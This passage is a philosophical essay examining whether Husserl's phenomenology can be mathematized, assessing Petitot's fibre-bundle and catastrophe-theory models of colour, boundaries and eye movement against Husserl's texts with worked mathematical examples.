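On that second answer, arithmetic isn't mathematical in Husserl's strict sense. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, if a mechanical procedure can list the axioms, leaves some sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. Alfred Tarski showed that an elementary version of Euclidean geometry is complete, although his axioms come from a general scheme and do not form a finite list. A domain such as arithmetic can therefore fail to be a definite manifold and still be open to mathematics. So even if Husserl is right that consciousness isn't a definite manifold, he hasn't shown that it can't be studied mathematically.

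Husserl doesn't rule out modelling. He says that exact and descriptive sciences can combine, but that neither can ever take the other's place. At the end of the discussion he leaves open the "mathesis of experiences" from Seron's table, which would replace what people find in experience with strict ideals. He also admits that the relation between description and exact determination is an unsolved problem that he isn't yet ready to treat fully.

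Two further details of the text favour the modeller. Husserl compares phenomenology only with geometry, and he sets formal mathematics aside in a sentence, on the ground that phenomenology is about a particular subject matter and formal mathematics is not. Yet formalizing differs from idealizing. Idealizing a chalk line means thinking of it as having no width, whereas formalizing "the front wall appeared before the side wall" means dropping the walls and keeping the relation "before", which doesn't require making anything more exact. In the *Crisis* Husserl often writes as if making something mathematical just meant idealizing it, although he knew that algebra works by emptying symbols of content. His objection to exact essences applies to idealization, but not obviously to a model that only records which appearances come before others or are parts of them.

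Husserl also holds that no concept can fully capture a single experience, but that each experience has an essence, which could recur in countless instances and includes exactly the vagueness the experience has. That is most of what a modeller needs to treat possible experiences as points in a space. Similarly, there are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so most real numbers have no description, yet mathematicians still reason about them. A modeller must also decide which experiences lie close together, and there the vagueness will again cause difficulty.

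### Petitot's reply and Yoshimi's

Petitot had been moving for years towards the editors' reply that Husserl's objection reflected only the mathematics of his day. In *Structuralisme et phénoménologie*, a talk on catastrophe theory, Thom's mathematics of sudden jumps, Petitot (1982) said that scientists mostly ignored the side of the theory that concerns phenomenology, and that this side had great rational dignity. By 2004 he had a bundle model, which attaches a space of colours to every place in the visual field. He says that the model reproduces Husserl's description of how colour covers a surface, and that this proves the description can be put into mathematics, "contrary to Husserl's assertion".

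Petitot also traces Husserl's mistake to his insistence that experiences are not in space, which was so firm that in *Thing and Space* Husserl attacks Kant for calling space a form of intuition. According to Petitot, this left Husserl with only one geometry, that of physical space. Husserl constantly used geometrical language to describe how appearances spread out and pass into one another, but only as metaphor, and he never quite admitted that a second geometry was at work.

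The diagnosis is better than the complaint that Husserl wrote too early to know the relevant mathematics. Fibre bundles date only from the 1930s, and Thom's theory came later still, but topology already existed in 1913, when Husserl was at Göttingen, one of the best places in the world to learn about it. More importantly, he said that words like "notched" are *essentially* inexact, and that claim doesn't depend on which techniques were available at the time. Bundles and catastrophes have definitions as exact as that of a circle. Petitot has shown that mathematics can express more of a description than Husserl expected, but he hasn't shown that the exact version is the same as the inexact one.

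In 1993 Petitot conceded that his approach "betrays" the letter of Husserl, but said this was the only way to revive Husserl's spirit. Petitot may have conceded too much. Yoshimi (2007), in *Mathematizing phenomenology*, argues that no betrayal is necessary, because the doctrines that seem to exclude mathematics from phenomenology don't. He adds that Husserl himself used mathematical methods in phenomenology. His main example is Husserl's use of concepts from what is now dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. He draws on *Thing and Space* and Husserl's writings on time, among other works.

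*Ideas I* itself contains some evidence for this. Ten pages before asking whether consciousness is a mathematical manifold, Husserl says that the clarity with which a person has something in mind varies continuously, as intensities do. Unlike an ordinary intensity, clarity has a fixed upper limit. He calls complete darkness the "zero limit" and full clarity the "one limit", so clarity is very nearly a variable that takes values between 0 and 1. Husserl gives no way of measuring it, so Petitot might count it as another metaphor, but Husserl seriously means the ordering, the continuity and the two end points as description.

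Husserl goes further in his lectures on time. If (*t*, *s*) stands for the moment *s* of a melody as a listener retains it at the later moment *t*, the whole experience fills a triangle of pairs with *s* ≤ *t*, in which every *t* has its own continuum of retained moments. Husserl describes this sort of structure, a continuum whose phases are themselves continua. He treats the present as a point, an ideal limit.

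But these lectures can also support the opposite conclusion, that Husserl broke his own rule and his description suffered for it. Points and limits are exact notions of the kind that *Ideas I* excludes from phenomenology. The law that turns what is just past into something further past allows no exceptions, so a mind that obeyed it would never lose anything. Husserl accepts that such a mind is ideally possible, but ordinary people forget, and find a gap where the past should be. Sometimes, too, something happens that nothing had led them to expect, which is hard to explain if the future always grows smoothly out of what they retain. Husserl seems to have decided from the idea of a continuum what the experience must be like before examining it. Anyone who mathematizes inexact essences risks forcing a mathematical regularity on the experience in this way.

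The objection is a strong one against citing Husserl's practice as permission, since his doing something doesn't show that his principles allow it. But it doesn't affect Yoshimi's reading of those principles or show that every mathematical description of time must fail. A modeller could make the strength of each retained moment proportional to e^(−*k*(*t* − *s*)), where *k* sets the speed of fading, and drop the moment when it becomes weak enough. Such a model would represent forgetting, but it would also give each act of forgetting an exact time, which no one has ever noticed in their own experience.

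### Whether topology avoids the difficulty

Petitot might answer that he needs no such exact quantities. Topologists ignore length and angle and study what survives stretching and bending. Thom was interested in forms that keep their type under any small change, which sounds close to what a botanist means by "notched". Suppose the top edge of a leaf has the height

*h*(*x*) = *b x*² − *x*⁴

at a distance *x* from its midline, in centimetres. If *b* is negative or zero, the leaf has a single rounded tip. If *b* is positive, it has two lobes with a notch between them, and the notch is *b*²/4 deep. For *b* = 2 that makes 1 centimetre, and for *b* = 1.9 about 0.9 centimetres. A botanist would call both leaves notched, and so would Thom. The type has a firm identity and plenty of room for variation within it, much as Husserl said of morphological kinds.

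When *b* is close to 0, the formula gives notches to leaves that no botanist would call notched. At *b* = 0.001, the leaf still has two lobes and a notch, but the notch is two and a half nanometres deep, about the width of a DNA molecule. The modeller can require a depth of at least a millimetre, but this exact cutoff excludes a notch of 0.99 millimetres. Grading leaves from 0 to 1 removes the cutoff, but it assigns exact degrees of notchedness, such as 0.62 and 0.63, to leaves that nobody can tell apart.

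A topological model doesn't escape Husserl's objection, but it is an improvement on a model that relies on lengths and angles, where every small difference matters. In a topological model, small differences matter only at the boundaries between types. Elsewhere they can be ignored, as the botanist ignores them.

This suggests a way to use such models without being misled by them. In the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl describes a visible boundary as a place where neighbouring qualities differ by a finite gap that, in a phrase Petitot quotes, is "not too small". He doesn't say how small is too small, and an observer couldn't say either. If the edge of a shadow fades out over the width of a finger, a modeller who represents it as a mathematical discontinuity has to put it on an exact line somewhere within that width. The modeller can then move the line a little and see which results change.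 Those results depend on where the line was drawn, and only the results that stay the same can be about what the observer sees.

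## Coloured surfaces and their boundaries in Petitot's geometry

Petitot's model of coloured surfaces starts from the third of Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, *Zur Lehre von den Ganzen und Teilen* ("On the Theory of Wholes and Parts"). Husserl published it in 1901, before *Ideas I*, and revised it in 1913. In it he asks which parts of a thing could exist without the rest, and how the parts of what we see come to stand out from one another.

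### Colour and extent in the third Investigation

A person can imagine a horse's head staying as it is while everything around it, including the rest of the horse, changes or vanishes. Husserl calls a part like this a piece. No one can imagine the head's chestnut colour without the surface it covers, and he calls a dependent part of this kind a moment. One of his eidetic laws is that a seen colour must cover some extent.

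Husserl takes the argument for this from his teacher, the psychologist Carl Stumpf. As a green patch shrinks, there is less and less green, though it doesn't turn bluer or paler, and when the patch has shrunk to nothing, no green is left. If colour and extent were separate things that merely always occurred together, the colour might disappear when the extent did, but it would make no sense for the colour to dwindle with the extent while remaining exactly as green as before. Stumpf concludes that the two are parts of a single content. Husserl agrees but corrects one point. The patch's own instance of green dwindles, not the shade, which other patches can share.

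Pieces are not always visibly distinct. The left half of a sheet of paper could exist without the right half, but on an evenly white sheet nobody sees two halves. Husserl says they fuse. They would also fuse if the white shaded gradually into grey, since two neighbouring areas form an "undifferentiated unity" whenever each quality of one passes continuously into the matching quality of the other, and separate where a quality changes abruptly.

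A difference between two qualities is a jump only if the qualities are spread over something that varies continuously, such as space or time. Two notes in a chord differ in pitch, but neither stops where the other begins, because they don't lie side by side. Space has no breaks of its own, so on Husserl's account an area gets its border from the colours that cover it.

### A copy of colour space at every place

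Petitot puts all this into a **fibre bundle**. The bundle has a base *M*, which here is the space the surface occupies, and a fibre *F*, which is the space of possible colours. The total space *E* contains every combination of a place and a colour. A point of *E* amounts to "this shade here", whether or not the surface really has that shade there. The projection

π: *E* → *M*

takes each such combination to its place and drops the colour. All the points of *E* that π sends to one place *x* form the fibre over *x*, which is the full range of colours that could occur at *x*.

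The bundle must satisfy two axioms. Every fibre must have the same structure as *F*, and the bundle must be locally trivial, which means that each place has a neighbourhood *U* over which *E* looks like the product *U* × *F*, the set of pairs of places and colours. A bundle can still twist over *M* as a whole. For example, a paper ring and a Möbius band both consist of a short line attached to every point of a circle. They look the same over any short arc, but going once round the Möbius band turns the line upside down.

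So far the surface has no actual colour. A **section** gives it one by choosing a single point from each fibre. It is a map *s* from *M* to *E* that satisfies

π(*s*(*x*)) = *x*.

The section *s* takes each place to a point in *E* that represents its colour, and projecting that point back down must return the same place. Neighbouring areas fuse where *s* is continuous and separate where it jumps. In *Sheaf Mereology and Space Cognition*, Petitot (1994) uses sections to define when a simple statement about what someone sees is true. For example, "The sky is blue" is true if the section over the whole sky stays inside the part of *E* where the colours are blue.

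Petitot matches Husserl's description to the mathematics at five levels.

| In the description | In the mathematics |
|---|---|
| How colour covers this particular surface | One section |
| The visible jumps in that colour | The discontinuities of the section |
| The law that links one kind of quality, such as colour, to one space | One bundle |
| The law that qualities depend on extent | The general structure of a bundle |
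| The purely formal version of that law | The axioms for bundles |

The upper rows fit Husserl well. He says that the law linking colour to extent does not assign any particular colour to any particular extent, and the bundle likewise allows every section. The fourth row is more doubtful. A map of land prices is also a section of a bundle, yet many things without extent have a price. So the structure of a bundle does not itself make it impossible for a colour to exist without an extent. It records that each instance of a colour has a place, and the modeller has to add that each instance must have one.

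### A strip with one jump

Take a strip of paper 10 centimetres long, and let *x* be the distance from its left end. Give each colour as a wavelength in nanometres. (This is a simplification, since most colours people see come from mixtures of wavelengths.) The strip has the colour

*f*(*x*) = 480 + 2*x* for *x* up to 6, and *f*(*x*) = 600 beyond that.

The strip begins blue, reaches a bluish green of 492 at *x* = 6, and then jumps to orange. Petitot follows Thom in calling a point regular if the section is continuous throughout some neighbourhood of it, and singular otherwise. *K* is the set of singular points. Here *K* contains only *x* = 6, which divides the strip in two.

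When a surface has several qualities, a point belongs to *K* if any of them jumps there. If the paper also changes from smooth to rough at *x* = 8, *K* contains both 6 and 8. Petitot and Smith (1997), in *Physics and the Phenomenal World*, call *K* the "morphology" of whatever a person is looking at. Their example is a black dog with brown spots, where *K* consists of the edges of the spots and the dog's outline.

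The strip also has a boundary of another kind. Suppose that "blue" ends at 490 nanometres. The wavelength reaches 490 at *x* = 5 without a jump, since it is 489.8 a millimetre to the left and 490.2 a millimetre to the right, but the colour passes from one category into another. Petitot counts this as a further discontinuity, which can occur even where the section is continuous. The strip then has two parts if we go by jumps and three if we go by colour names.

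*K* does not always match the edges that people see. If the orange were replaced with 492.1 nanometres, the section would still jump at *x* = 6 and *K* would not change, but nobody could see so small a difference. If the orange stayed but the wavelength climbed steadily from 492 to 600 nanometres over a tenth of a millimetre, the section would be continuous and *K* would be empty, yet anyone would see a sharp edge. Husserl allowed for both cases, because he says that he does not mean "continuity" with mathematical exactness, and he distinguishes sharp borders from blurred ones.

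A modeller can repair the definition with two thresholds, counting a point as part of an edge if two points within half a millimetre of it have wavelengths that differ by at least 5 nanometres. This gives the right answer in both cases, but the edge of the original strip is now a band a millimetre wide. In *Rethinking Boundaries*, a paper in the same 1994 volume as Petitot's, the philosopher Wojciech Zelaniec makes the general point that the boundaries we find in things are often "zones rather than skins", while a topologist's boundary has no thickness.

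The colour of the edge is also unclear. The formula assigns the colour 492 to the edge, *x* = 6, but it could just as well assign 600. Petitot mentions in a footnote that mathematicians define sections over regions without their edges, whereas the regions people see seem to include theirs. If both parts of the strip include the edge, it should be both bluish green and orange, but a section gives each point only one colour.

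Petitot also links borders to jumps more tightly than his source does. He quotes Husserl as saying that separation rests on discontinuity. The quotation omits the German words *hier vielfach* ("here in many cases"), and Husserl soon adds that this kind of separation covers only a very limited area. The lectures of 1907 are closer to Petitot's version, since Husserl says there that no image stands out from its surroundings without a discontinuity in quality.

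Kanizsa's triangle tests the stronger claim, because along much of its border the paper is the same white on both sides. Husserl could answer that the triangle usually looks brighter than the paper around it, so the perceived brightness does jump. Petitot and Smith cannot give this answer, because they treat the qualities in their model as belonging to the objects themselves. In their model, *K* therefore leaves out much of the triangle's border.

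Sounds and smells need separate treatment. Husserl says that they spread through space without occupying it as a colour occupies a wall, and that we picture them as a kind of fluid. Petitot connects this with Thom's distinction between saliences, which have borders, and pregnances, which diffuse. He names two equations that pregnances obey. For a smell, the relevant one is the heat equation,

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D* ∂²*u*/∂*x*²,

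where *u* is the strength of the smell and *D* sets how fast it spreads. Under this equation a jump in *u* smooths out at once, which explains rather well why a smell has no edge. The wave equation, Petitot's other example, has the opposite effect. It carries a sharp front along intact, as when a clap reaches a listener. So the equations divide smells from sounds, while Husserl puts them together.

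### The colour of a single point

Constructing the bundle requires a space of colours *F*. But people see coloured areas, never a shade on its own, and the colour usually varies across an area. Petitot cites a note to the 1907 lectures in which Husserl discusses this problem. Husserl's solution is to divide an area into smaller ones until each has a uniform colour. If the colour varies everywhere, the division has to continue to the limit, where the simple quality becomes "the fullness of a spatial point".

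Petitot's mathematical version of this is the **germ**. Two sections have the same germ at a point if they agree on some neighbourhood of it, however small. At *x* = 3 the strip has the colour 486. A second strip that is 486 everywhere has the same colour at that point but a different germ, because its colour isn't rising. A third strip that follows the formula 480 + 2*x* only between 2.9 and 3.1 has the same germ at *x* = 3 as the first. A germ therefore contains both the colour at a point and how the colour changes immediately around it.

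Petitot says that this corresponds perfectly to Husserl's phrase, but there are two difficulties. The first is that Husserl was looking for a simple quality, and a germ includes variation. The second is that getting from germs to the shade 486 requires specifying when two germs have the same colour, whether they are at the same point or at different points. The construction was supposed to make it possible to judge that two shades are the same, so it can't rely on that judgement.

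Stumpf's shrinking patch raises the other difficulty. As the patch gets smaller, there is less green to see, and at a point there would be none. The section, however, keeps its full value however small the patch gets, even at a point. Husserl asks in the note whether the general concept of a quality depends on "idealizing", the passage to a limit that also yields the geometer's circle. If it does, then the fibre *F* is already an idealization, and the model's exactness comes from the modeller, as Husserl had said it would.

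Petitot's 1994 paper offers a partial solution. It takes colourings of whole areas as basic, with rules for restricting them to smaller areas and for fitting them together. Mathematicians call this structure a sheaf, and the paper derives points from it. A sheaf suits the description better because people see areas. *The Bounds of Axiomatisation*, another paper in that volume, supports the choice of tools. It argues that algebraic geometers and topologists had largely solved the problem of a geometry without measurement in the 1960s, and that one of their ideas was to treat regions as more basic than points.

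### Thom's landscapes

Someone might still ask why blue should end at 490 nanometres. Petitot's suggestion is to give the space of colours a dynamics, as in Thom's theory. Write *y* = (wavelength − 490)/20, and imagine a ball rolling in a landscape whose height is

*V*(*y*) = *y*⁴/4 − *y*²/2.

*V* has valleys at *y* = −1 (470 nanometres) and *y* = 1 (510 nanometres), with a ridge between them at *y* = 0 (490 nanometres). The ball's velocity is −*V*′(*y*) = *y* − *y*³, so it rolls downhill. From a wavelength of 486 nanometres it ends up at 470, and from 492 it ends up at 510. The bottom of each valley is an attractor, which Petitot interprets as the prototype of a category, the bluest blue or the greenest green. The category itself is the attractor's basin, the set of starting points from which the ball reaches it. Petitot notes that some artificial neural networks work in this way. If such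 a network receives a damaged version of a stored pattern, it settles into the stored one.

The rolling must represent classifying a colour rather than seeing it, because a person who looks at light of 486 nm calls it blue but doesn't see it change to the colour of light at 470 nm.

Thom was more interested in what happens when the landscape changes. Add a tilt *b*:

*V*(*y*) = *y*⁴/4 − *y*²/2 + *by*.

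At the bottom of a valley, the slope *y*³ − *y* + *b* is zero and the ground curves upwards. A valley disappears when the curvature there, 3*y*² − 1, also reaches zero. This happens at *y* = ±1/√3, where setting the slope to zero gives *b* = ±2/(3√3), or about ±0.385. There are two valleys when *b* lies between these values and one when it lies outside them.

At *b* = −0.5, the ball rests in the only valley, near *y* = 1.19. As *b* rises, the ball drifts left, reaching 1 when *b* is 0 and about 0.58 when *b* is 0.385. There the valley flattens out, and the ball rolls down to about −1.15. The landscape changes smoothly throughout, but the ball's position switches from one side to the other. Mathematicians call such a change in the attractors a bifurcation. If *b* falls again, the ball stays on the left until *b* reaches −0.385.

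Petitot and Smith use this idea to explain boundaries in matter. The observable qualities at each place in a material depend on the attractor of some internal process there, and *K* consists of the places where one attractor gives way to another. Their main examples are phase transitions, such as a solid melting when its temperature passes a critical value. They hold that such boundaries exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Molecules cause the boundaries, but a description of the molecules one by one would not include them. They hope to base a qualitative physics on these boundaries, a science of the everyday world of colours, surfaces and bodies that is compatible with ordinary physics.

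The landscape alone does not determine where the boundary on a strip falls. Let the tilt be *b* = (*x* − 5)/10, which runs from −0.5 at the left end to 0.5 at the right. If the state stays in its valley until the valley disappears, working from left to right puts the boundary at about *x* = 8.85, and working from right to left puts it at about 1.15. If every place settles into whichever valley is deeper, the boundary is at *x* = 5. Thom discussed both rules. The places on a finished strip lie side by side, so the first rule gives no answer until the modeller specifies the order in which the strip formed. The second rule needs no such order, but the modeller must explain how every place reaches the deeper valley.

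### The dispute over catastrophe theory

Critics attacked catastrophe theory partly because of this freedom. In the 1970s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it to many subjects outside physics. In one of his models, a dog switches suddenly between attack and flight as its rage and fear vary. The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler objected in 1977 and 1978 that models like this used quantities nobody had properly defined and seldom led to testable predictions. Thom was unmoved, and later titled a book of interviews *Prédire n'est pas expliquer* ("To Predict Is Not to Explain").

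The two-coloured strip illustrates the critics' complaint. Anyone who already knows where the edge is can choose a landscape, a tilt and a rule that put a jump there, even if the edge exists because someone glued orange paper to blue paper and not because an attractor lost its stability.

Petitot and Smith answer the charge that their theory doesn't make the usual causal predictions by saying that it makes structural ones. They compare these with the geometrical constraints on crystals, snowflakes, honeycombs and the ornaments of the Alhambra. Whatever process made a pattern, its symmetry must be geometrically possible. A pattern that repeats across a plane, for example, can't have fivefold rotational symmetry. Thom's classification similarly limits the forms that sudden jumps can take.

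Such limits can have testable consequences. Let a second condition *a* vary as well:

*V*(*y*) = *y*⁴/4 − *ay*²/2 + *by*.

When *a* is positive and *b* = 0, there are two equally deep valleys, at *y* = ±√*a*. When *a* is zero or negative, there is only one. If every place settles into the deeper valley, there is an edge along the line *b* = 0 that stops where *a* reaches zero, and the jump across it is 2√*a*. If *a* grows in proportion to the distance from the end of the edge, the jump 4 centimetres from the end is twice as large as the jump 1 centimetre from it. If a painter had faded the edge out evenly, the jump at 4 centimetres would be four times as large as the jump at 1 centimetre, so a measurement could tell the two kinds of edge apart.

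Phase transitions, the example that Petitot and Smith rely on most, provide a test of the model. It correctly predicts that the boundary between a liquid and its vapour ends at a critical point. But it also predicts that the difference in density between them shrinks as the square root of the distance in temperature from that point, when it actually shrinks roughly as the cube root. The rate is wrong because molecules close to the critical point fluctuate together over long distances, and a smooth landscape of this kind averages the fluctuations away.

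So a structural prediction can explain something if there is independent reason to think a smooth landscape governs the process. Petitot gives no such reason for colour categories, and the critics are right that describing them as two valleys just restates the fact that there are two categories. Speech sounds are a better case. Petitot and Smith cite Petitot's models of how listeners divide a continuous stream of sound into phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another. These models use a space of acoustic cues, such as the delay before the voice starts in "ba" and "pa". Experimenters can vary the cue in small steps and find where listeners switch from one sound to the other, so they can show that a model of the boundary is wrong.

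### Whether the dependence runs one way

Bundles and sections don't depend on Thom's dynamics, so a critic of catastrophe theory could still accept them. Petitot uses them in the 1994 paper mainly because they show that colour depends on extent. Extent is the base, which can exist by itself, while colour is in the fibres and can't.

In the same paper, however, he describes the bundle of colours as trivial, meaning that *E* is simply the product of the space *M* and the colours *F*. A product has two projections, one taking the pair (place, colour) to the place and the other taking it to the colour. If a modeller uses the second, the colours become the base and the places become the fibre. A section then assigns a place to every colour, as in a printed colour chart. The product itself gives no reason to prefer either projection, and Petitot needs the second one himself to say that one surface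 is lighter than another. The one-sided dependence comes from his decision to treat the first projection as fundamental.

In the third Investigation, Husserl uses colour and extent as his example of parts that depend on each other, because in anything we see, we cannot conceive of either without the other. His example of one-sided dependence is a judgement, which needs the ideas it is about, although a person can have those ideas without judging anything.

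Petitot can cite Husserl's 1907 lectures for support, since they say that colours get their order from places and not the reverse. This claim is about order, not existence. Shuffling the colours on the strip gives each colour new neighbours but leaves each place's neighbours unchanged. Colours therefore depend on places for their order, even if neither colour nor extent can exist without the other. Zelaniec gives a relevant warning that the philosopher Roman Ingarden distinguished several kinds of dependence and criticised Husserl for running them together.

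Requiring every point of *M* to have a colour brings the model into line with the third Investigation, because an uncoloured place becomes as impossible as a colour without a place. But then the bundle no longer shows that extent can exist alone, which was Petitot's reason for preferring it. Logic can express a mutual dependence more directly, with one statement for each direction. *The Formalisation of Husserl's Theory of Wholes and Parts*, by the philosopher Peter Simons, applies logic to the same text. However, a modeller also needs topology, because statements of dependence alone don't specify where a colour varies continuously and where it jumps.

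### What a bundle adds to a function

Topology doesn't necessarily require a bundle. When *E* is a product, a section has the form *s*(*x*) = (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *f* is an ordinary function from places to colours. Everything in the example of the strip, including the set *K*, the category boundary at *x* = 5 and the germs, can be worked out from *f* alone. We can still distinguish the law, which is now the set of all such functions, from a particular surface, which is one of them. Zelaniec asks whether topology gives philosophers only "things which we have always known, but in a new packaging", and for a painted wall it mostly does.

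For colour, Petitot's mathematics is little more than a function that is continuous in some places and not in others. Husserl had already used the words "continuous" and "discontinuity" for this, and warned his readers not to take them in an exact sense. This weakens Petitot's claim to have refuted him.

A texture can include direction, as on a ball covered in short fur that lies flat. At each point the fur can lie in any direction along the surface, so the fibre is a circle of directions. Each point has its own circle, and the circles can't all be matched up continuously over the whole ball. Describing the fur's direction therefore takes a section of a bundle rather than a function from places to one fixed set of directions. There is also a theorem that no continuous section exists. However anyone combs the fur, its direction will break down in at least one place, in a tuft, a parting or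 a whorl, so *K* can't be empty.

This law holds for every possible furry ball, and it is closer to what Husserl meant by an eidetic law than anything in the model about colour. But someone looking at the ball from the front may see no break, since the fur on half a ball can lie smoothly everywhere. They will expect a whorl at the back only if they already take what they see as one side of a closed surface.

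## How movement and time make changing views into one object

A person can take the front of the furry ball as one side of a closed surface only if they treat the front view and the possible views from elsewhere as views of one thing. Husserl's 1907 lectures, *Thing and Space*, are largely about how people do this. Zahavi writes in *Husserl's Phenomenology* that Husserl became interested in bodily movement because he wanted to know what lets us take different appearances as appearances of the same object. Someone watching a horse race feels their eyes move as they follow the horse, and Husserl thought nobody could perceive objects without such feelings.

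Petitot starts, as Husserl does, from the simplest case, in which the objects and the perceiver's body stay still and only the eyes move.

### The visual field as a bounded surface

Husserl treats the visual field as a system of places that keep their order while the colours filling them constantly change. He describes the field as two-dimensional, continuous, homogeneous and finite. Petitot recognises this as the description of a **manifold**, a space that looks like ordinary flat space around each of its points.

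To show that the field has two dimensions, Husserl starts from the borders of the patches people see instead of counting coordinates. A patch's border is a line, which can be divided into pieces. These pieces meet at points, which can't be divided. It takes two steps to get from the patch to the points, so the field has two dimensions. Petitot describes this as taking the boundary of a boundary, which isn't quite right, because the boundary of a disc is a circle and a circle has no boundary. Husserl's version works because he first cuts the circle into arcs.

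Two of the four properties conflict. In a homogeneous space, for any two points, some symmetry carries one to the other. But no symmetry of a disc carries its centre to its rim, because a point on the rim doesn't have the disc on every side. Petitot notices a related problem: people see so poorly at the edge of the visual field that the edge has only a rough location. He concludes that modelling the field requires a manifold whose resolution varies from place to place, but this also makes the centre different from the edge.

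Because the field is finite, Petitot says, no single view can present a thing completely, and perceivers must join successive views together. (Finiteness can't be the whole reason. A die fits easily into the visual field and still hides at least three of its faces.)

### An eye tracing a square

Kinaesthetic states, the felt positions and movements of the eyes, head and body, make up a space that Petitot calls *K*. (In his model of coloured surfaces, *K* is a set of edges instead.) *K* has several dimensions because the eyes, head and trunk can each turn in several ways, within anatomical limits. A movement is a path in *K*, which assigns a state *k*(*t*) to each moment *t*. A second space, *I*, contains every possible filling of the visual field. Each point of *I* is a whole image, which Petitot's bundle model treats as a section over the field, so *I* has infinitely many dimensions.

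Husserl argues that a state in *K* does not go with a particular image in *I*. An example he uses a little later, for a different purpose, helps to show why. An eye traces the outline of a square from corner *a* at the top left to *b*, *c*, *d* and back to *a*. Suppose each side takes up 10 degrees of the visual field. Corner *b* appears 10 degrees to the right of centre when the eye is fixed on *a*, and *a* appears 10 degrees to the left of centre when the eye reaches *b*. The person sees one square throughout, but the figure in the visual field is different at each corner.

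Any state in *K* can occur with any image in *I*. Someone could swap the square for a circle while the eye stayed at *a*, so the eye's position doesn't determine the figure. The figure doesn't determine the eye's position either, since the eye would see the same figure from a new position if someone slid the square to the left and the eye followed it.

But the eye's movement does determine how the image changes. If the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, whatever is in view shifts 10 degrees to the left. After the eye has traced all four sides of the square, the shifts cancel out and the first image returns, provided the square hasn't changed. Petitot therefore says that paths in *K* act on paths in *I*. Given a starting image, a movement of the eye produces a path through *I* that matches it moment by moment. The same movement in front of a circle or a bookshelf would produce a different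 path of the same type. Husserl associates movements with these types of path, not with single images.

Husserl uses the square to show that the two series feel different. Each figure in the visual field points ahead to the next, and someone tracing the square is aware of a single thing running through them all, while the eye positions only follow one another. He calls the eye positions the "circumstances" and the figures the "appearances". People need the felt movement to see the square, but it isn't part of how the square looks.

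### A window on six letters

To explain how the figures connect, Petitot gives each eye position its own copy of the visual field. The copies for neighbouring positions overlap, and a **gluing map** identifies the places they share. He takes this from a note in which Husserl says that the field at one stage is displaced against the field at the next, so that only part of each coincides.

Imagine a strip with the letters ABCDEF and a window four letters wide that slides along it one letter at a time. The views are ABCD, BCDE and CDEF, which contain twelve letters in all. Number the places in the window from 1 to 4. When the window moves one step to the right, the letter at place *n* moves to place *n* − 1, so the gluing map is

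φ(*n*) = *n* − 1 for *n* = 2, 3 and 4.

The map is undefined at place 1 because A has left the window, and it sends no letter to place 4 because E is new.

With these maps, the twelve letters reduce to six. C, for example, is at place 3 in the first view, place 2 in the second and place 1 in the third, and the maps combine these three places into one letter of the strip. Husserl says that an **intentional ray** runs through the images and links such places, and that everything on one ray presents the same point of the object. The maps must also be consistent, or one C could count as two letters. They are consistent here because the map from the first view straight to the third, *n* − 2, gives the same result as the two steps taken in turn, (*n* − 1) − 1.

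Once the views are joined, we can reverse the description and speak of a window moving over a strip that was there all along. Petitot illustrates this with a picture of a small square window moving diagonally across a dodecahedron. He thinks the reversal explains how people come to experience an object as something outside their own changing experiences.

Petitot sometimes overstates what movement determines, as when he says that an initial image and a path in *K* define the images that follow. Someone who sees ABCD and moves the window one step to the right can work out that the next view will start with BCD, but not that the new letter will be E.

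Petitot also says that the ability to trace points from image to image defines the consciousness of unity. This is doubtful, because software that stitches overlapping photographs into a panorama traces points in the same way, and few people would say it is conscious of a landscape. Tracing may well be necessary for seeing one thing through many views, but Petitot gives no argument that it is sufficient.

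A panorama is also flat, like everything in this simplest case. As the woman walks around the house, the front wall narrows and then disappears, so the gluing maps have to compress places and drop some of them. The front and the back have no places in common, and only a chain of maps through the side walls connects them. That chain doesn't show that the house is closed. If a window passes over ABCDEF and then over ABCDEF again, the letters may be written once around a drum or twice along a straight strip. A person could tell which by whether they felt themselves go round in a circle. They could therefore also tell whether the ball has a back where the fur must break.

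### What movement adds when the letters repeat

In the first example the letters alone determine the gluing, since no letter occurs twice. Now suppose the window shows ABAB and, after one move to the right, BABA. If the window moved one place, the two views share the letters BAB, and the strip reads ABABA. If it moved three places, they share only a single B, and the strip reads ABABABA. (It can't have moved two places, because the last two letters of the first view, AB, would have to match the first two of the second, BA.) The same pair of views therefore fits both a five-letter object and a seven-letter one.

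Someone who felt the window move one place knows they have seen five letters of the strip, while someone who felt it move three places knows they have seen seven. Without any feeling of movement, they couldn't tell the direction either, since a move of one or three places to the left also fits both views. Petitot calls kinaesthetic paths "gluing protocols". The name fits here because the movement determines which places in the two views are the same when the images don't.

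This ambiguity arises only if the window jumps. If it slid slowly, the viewer would see the letters cross the window and could count them. Husserl insists that views must pass continuously into one another, and when they do, movement is less often needed to find the right gluing. It is still needed for a blank wall, which looks the same however far the eye has moved.

Felt movement also helps people tell what moved, as with the house on a turntable, since pulling the strip left past a still window would give the same views. Petitot says the visual system can work backwards from a path of images to the path of eye movements that produced it. This can work only if the objects are at rest and the scene is varied enough. Husserl held that felt movement has to come first, because people can experience objects as moving only once they can separate that motion from their own.

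Overgaard, in *Visual perception and self-movement*, denies that people have to experience themselves as actively moving to see three-dimensional objects. A passenger sitting still on a train, for example, sees solid houses go by. Husserl could reply that the passenger knows how the houses would look to someone who got out and walked. Seeing solid things would then require the ability to move, but not any particular movement.

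### Protention as a direction of change

The gluing maps described so far connect views that have already occurred, but each view also includes an anticipation of what immediately follows, called protention. Petitot represents protention as a small deformation of the present image, given by the derivative of the path of images, d*i*/d*t*. This derivative is a **tangent vector**, which gives the direction and speed at which the image is changing at that moment. If the brightness of a wall rises by 3 units per degree from left to right, and the eye turns to the right at 2 degrees per second, every place in the visual field brightens by 6 units per second.

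Husserl's wording partly supports him. In the lectures and their appendices, Husserl writes of a "differential" that determines the direction in which appearances progress, and says that each appearance points both forwards and back. He also says that a person can go from any one appearance to others in very different directions.

That last remark causes trouble for the model, because a path has only one derivative at each moment. A woman standing at the corner of a house may go left, go right or stay where she is, and has some idea of what she would see in each case. The model needs a rule that gives a change of image for every movement she might make. For eye movements this is easy to write down. If the eye moves at speed *u* to the right and *v* upwards, the brightness *f* at each place changes at the rate

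*u* ∂*f*/∂*x* + *v* ∂*f*/∂*y*.

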